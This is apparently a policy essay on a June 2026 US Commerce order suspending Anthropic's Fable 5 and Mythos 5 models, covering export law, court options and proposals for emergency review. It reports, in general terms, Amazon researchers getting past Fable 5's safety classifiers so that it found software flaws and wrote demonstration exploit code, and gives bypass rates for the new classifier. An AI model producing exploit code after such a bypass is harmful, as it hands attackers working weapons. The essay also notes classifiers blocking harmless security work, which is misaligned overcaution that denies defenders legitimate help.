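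### From Amazon's report to the lifting

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share an underlying model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers, blocked even some harmless cyber security work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work.

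Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed this on to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the next 24 hours as a scramble. Amazon is both a major investor in Anthropic and one of its competitors, so it is hard to guess whether Amazon stood to gain or lose from raising the issue.

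Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and officials had described their evidence only verbally. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the models from Americans as well. Its older models stayed available.

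Two weeks of private negotiations followed. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique, and the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, tested the old and new safeguards. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. He wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Users got Fable 5 back on 1 July, which is why some accounts count 19 days.

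Much of the rest depends on who is speaking.

| Claim | Who makes it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable 5, and it refused | David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, as reported by Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* | An unnamed senior official told Politico that the government had begged the company "for hours"; Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentions no such request |
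| The bypass made a cyber weapon usable | Sacks | Anthropic confirms one piece of demonstration code |
| Weaker models could do the same | Anthropic, from its own tests | More than 100 cyber security leaders made the same point in an open letter |
| Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply | Press reports | No named source |
| A China-linked group had gained access to Mythos | One press report with a single source | Anthropic says officials never raised it |
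| CAISI found the safeguards extremely strong | Anthropic | Lutnick announced his approval but gave no test results |

The Politico quotation, the open letter and the 90 minutes appear in Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The claim about China comes from *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026). Hoefer warned there, three days after the order, that almost everything known about it was second-hand. Anthropic has since given a detailed first-hand account, but it is an interested party.

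### Is an answer to a prompt an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. The letter takes effect immediately, without a public rule. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the tool as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States.

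The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). They are a section of the Export Control Reform Act on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The regulation fits a concern about Chinese spies, but it does not easily explain why a Canadian lawyer also needed a licence.

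It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But a Fable 5 user receives only the model's answers, not its weights. Commerce treated remote use of software as outside its export controls in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote use.

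One of Commerce's two possible replies is that access may leak some of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough. The rules on giving technology to foreigners inside the country exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

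The other reply is that some answers are controlled technology, such as those containing information needed to build equipment for cyber attacks. Rozenshtein finds this arguable. But it would justify controlling only those answers, and the letter restricted the models as a whole.

### What a court could decide

The export statute exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, so Anthropic could not have used that Act to argue that the evidence was too weak. The exemption also removes the Act's rules on public notice and comment, according to the official text on GovInfo.

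A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its legal powers, but such claims are hard to win. They generally succeed only if an agency has plainly gone beyond its statute, so a court may let a doubtful reading of the law stand. Changji Esquel, a spinning mill in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, brought such a claim after Commerce accused it of using forced labour, which it denied, and restricted American exports to it. A lower court refused the mill a temporary injunction. The D.C. Circuit (2022) heard its appeal but upheld the refusal.

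The June order might be more vulnerable in court, because Commerce's advisory opinions contradict it. But a judge would decide whether an answer to a prompt is an export, not whether Fable 5 was dangerous. Anthropic might have obtained the unclassified evidence through a constitutional due process claim, as the wind-farm company Ralls did, but probably not within 18 days.

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded the export statute and every other power it might rely on. It also invoked the rule that Congress must clearly authorise decisions of great economic or political importance,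 which the Supreme Court had used in February against the president's emergency tariffs. Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion sued, and courts often decline to rule on an order that is no longer in force. An agency can therefore use a doubtful power for two or three weeks with little risk that a judge will reject it.

### Applying the procedure to June

Commerce's order formally required a licence for foreigners, but in practice it shut the models down. An official could have foreseen this before signing by asking Anthropic whether it could separate foreign users from Americans. Someone may have asked, since the unnamed official describes hours of talks, but neither side has published a record of them. A witness would have written down any such question and its answer, and would have added only one person to the call.

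The order also combined two restrictions, one on Fable 5 and one on Mythos 5. Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but that does not obviously explain why Commerce restricted Mythos 5, whose users already had Anthropic's permission to use most of the abilities those safeguards blocked. If officials feared that Chinese spies had gained access to Mythos, that would be a separate reason and would need its own evidence. An approver who asked for a one-page justification for each model might have restored American defenders' access to Mythos 5 within days, rather than on 26 June.

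No outside approver is known to have seen the order before or after Lutnick signed it. Under a British-style limit of three working days, an independent approver would have had to rule on it by Wednesday 17 June. Under the American seven-day rule for surveillance, the restriction would have ended by Friday 19 June unless a judge had approved it. The restriction was lifted 13 days after the first deadline and 11 days after the second. The approver might have confirmed the order, but Commerce would first have had to put its evidence in writing. The review would have taken a few officials and a judge a weekend of work, and the restriction would have stayed in force in the meantime.

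Rasser's "24-hour scramble" suggests that even prior approval might have been possible. If officials spent a day deciding, they had time to call a judge who was already on duty. The emergency route should be for cases too urgent for that call.

Anthropic represented itself in the negotiations. In one respect it was better placed to do so than most companies would be, because it had engineers who understood the model and staff who already held clearances. But nobody represented its customers, whose interests differed from the company's once it began to bargain. For example, the new classifier flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also updated its privacy policy to allow it to collect information on users' citizenship, according to Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles. Both concessions may have been sensible, but a public advocate would have asked whether they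 were necessary. The advocate could also have questioned Amazon's researchers, whose report neither Legion nor the public could examine.

Secrecy protected very little in this case. Anthropic announced the order the same evening and described the suspected bypass in one sentence, as asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws. Bloomberg published the letter four days later. The exact prompts were worth keeping secret until the new classifier was ready, because anyone could have copied them, but the legal grounds and the general reason for the order were not worth keeping secret. The five steps described earlier would have required Commerce to publish both in a short notice, with a date for releasing more. The notice would take an afternoon to draft. A careless summary might help an attacker find the bypass, so an engineer should read it before publication.

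A technical check observed by an independent witness would have made the biggest difference. Anthropic says it used other models to reproduce the findings in Amazon's report. It says Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration code as Fable 5. If this is right, the shutdown kept almost nothing from attackers, because they could have used Kimi instead.

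An independent expert could have repeated these tests quickly. Anthropic said on the evening of the order that it had confirmed that other models had the same level of ability, so its tests seem to have taken hours rather than weeks. CAISI could do the tests, but it belongs to the department that issued the order. An expert who reported to the approver would have had no stake in justifying the order. The expert would have needed a secure room, access to both companies' test records and a fee for a few days' work.

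The expert should also look closely at the fix. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. If exactly 1 per cent of attempts succeeded, independently of each other, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

The company also says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker, and that repeated attempts may trigger its monitoring. An outsider could and should test both claims.

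Before judging the results, the approver needs to know what the law counts as dangerous. Hoefer distinguishes two approaches. A government can ask whether a model adds to what an adversary could already do, or it can restrict any model that has a sensitive ability, whatever else is available. The second approach is easier to administer and may be safer when harm is irreversible, because nobody can take back an ability that has spread. But in June it would also have covered the eight other models. An order against one company's product makes sense mainly under the first approach, where Anthropic's evidence is hard to rebut.

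For the last step, a report, Lutnick posted only one sentence on X and Anthropic published a blog post. The Atlantic Council writes that Lutnick's letter lifting the controls recorded Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. It adds that the two sides negotiated these terms privately, so other developers cannot tell what would satisfy Commerce next time. On 18 June, a House group reportedly asked Lutnick for his legal grounds, though the source, Tech Jack Solutions' *Congress Demands Legal Justification for Fable 5 Export Controls*, is weak.

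The Atlantic Council would require a written finding of broad, continuing harm, delivered to four congressional committees within 48 hours, which in this case would have meant by Sunday 14 June. It also wants emergency orders to expire after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence. An order issued on 12 June would have expired on 12 July, so the limit would not have shortened this one. About a month after the event, a witness could report on the test results, the calls of 12 June and the terms of the settlement, with the prompts in a secret annex. The report would take perhaps a week to write.

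### A real threat and a false alarm

The left column of the next table contains invented evidence, while the right column relies on Anthropic's account being correct. Officials know equally little on Friday evening in both columns.

| Day | The threat is real | The evidence is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 12 June | The order takes effect at once; the approver, expert and advocate hear of it that evening | The same |
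| Saturday 13 June | The expert repeats the bypass and gets attack code that no weaker model can write | The expert repeats the bypass, and eight other models write the same code |
| Monday 15 June | The advocate proposes a new filter, but the expert gets past it in an hour | The advocate proposes a new filter, and Commerce cannot show what harm would remain |
| Wednesday 17 June | The approver confirms the shutdown until 1 July | The approver ends the order, and Anthropic adds the filter within a week |
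| Afterwards | Fable 5 returns once a filter withstands the expert's attacks | The report explains why officials misjudged the evidence |

If the threat is real, the procedure causes no delay, because nobody waits for the approver. But an export order would not fully address the threat, because it restricts only foreigners and an American criminal could use the same bypass. Commerce got a complete shutdown only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. If it could have, it could have complied fully and left the dangerous model available to more than 300 million Americans. For a real emergency, Congress would need to provide a power over the model itself, as Lieu's kill switch bill does for incidents that have already happened.

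If the evidence is weak, users still lose the models for five days. The procedure could prevent this only by requiring approval first, and then a real attack might go ahead while the judge reads the file. But it can stop a mistake made in about a day from lasting 18 days. It would also allow a milder result. Rasser proposes a ladder of remedies: a patch and monitoring for a narrow bypass, restricted access for a more serious one, and an emergency order only for an acute threat.

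A wrong delay could do great harm. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a realistic simulated attack on a company network, up from almost none eighteen months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65. Woodward and Rogoyski cite these figures in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) but add that the AI-run campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords. A model that could reliably find new flaws for anyone who knew the right prompt would be more dangerous, because most organisations take weeks to install a fix.

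A wrong shutdown also does damage, spread over many more people. Defenders who use the models to find flaws lose their tool, while attackers can switch to another. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic security, says the June order hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no remedy under their contracts. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, put Anthropic's annual revenue rate in May at over $47 billion, or about $129 million a day. The company's direct loss was probably modest, though, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and customers could go back to the older models.

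A rough calculation with invented figures shows how the two prices interact. Suppose the shutdown costs everyone together $20 million a day, and attacks using the bypass would cause $1 billion of damage a day. If p is the probability that the threat is real, the shutdown is worthwhile when

p × $1,000 million > $20 million, or p > 2 per cent.

A warning from Amazon's own security researchers might well justify a probability above 2 per cent on Friday evening, even if nobody had checked it. If the expert's test on Saturday then reduced p to 0.5 per cent, each further day would prevent expected damage of $5 million at a cost of $20 million. Keeping the models off from 17 to 30 June would waste about $195 million. But if the threat were real, waiting from Friday to Wednesday for permission to act would cost $5 billion.

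These numbers support acting first and checking soon afterwards. So Lutnick may have had good reason to sign the letter on Friday, and Anthropic may still be right that the evidence did not justify what followed. The case for 18 days depends on what officials learned after the weekend, which they have not published.

### Speed, leaks and the shortage of experts

Rasser proposes a 72-hour emergency review, which in June would have ended on Monday the 15th at 5:21 p.m., followed by a full written decision within 30 days. Officials may object that nobody can evaluate a frontier model in three working days, when developers test their own for months. Rasser answers that an emergency review only has to check one claim against test results the government already has. CAISI would have had earlier work to draw on, since it has carried out more than 40 evaluations and has testing agreements with five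 developers, including Anthropic.

A later example supports him. The Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026, and the British and American testing institutes published a preliminary assessment of its cyber abilities a week later, on 23 July. They tried the model on 41 recent flaws in browser software and on a simulated company network, which was a much bigger job than repeating Amazon's prompts on a few models. Some claims will still be too complicated to settle by Wednesday. In those cases, the approver could extend the order for a few days at a time, with the agency explaining each time what remains to be tested.

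Witnesses could leak, but the June order leaked without any. By Friday evening, people at Amazon, Anthropic, the Treasury, Commerce and the White House already knew. A judge, an expert and an advocate would have added three more. They would not have needed to take anything away with them, because the expert could run the prompts on Anthropic's machines and the judge could read the results in a secure room. The secret would also have mattered only briefly, because the bypass lost most of its value once the new classifier was running.

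The shortage of people is more serious. Rasser says CAISI has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million since 2024, about a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would need $84 million a year. But much of that would pay for routine testing before release, and emergencies should be rare, so a court could probably manage with a list of ten or twelve security-cleared experts, with two on call at any time. It could borrow some from the national laboratories if they had no part in the original decision.

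Commerce made the shortage worse in June. Its order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models, and Rozenshtein points out that such a ban could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, who had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, would have needed a licence too. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees two weeks later, but only for Mythos 5. An emergency order should let anyone testing or repairing the model continue from the first hour, and the witness should keep a list of their names.

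The experts also need to hold clearances before the emergency starts. The vetting for Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months, about thirty times as long as the June order lasted.
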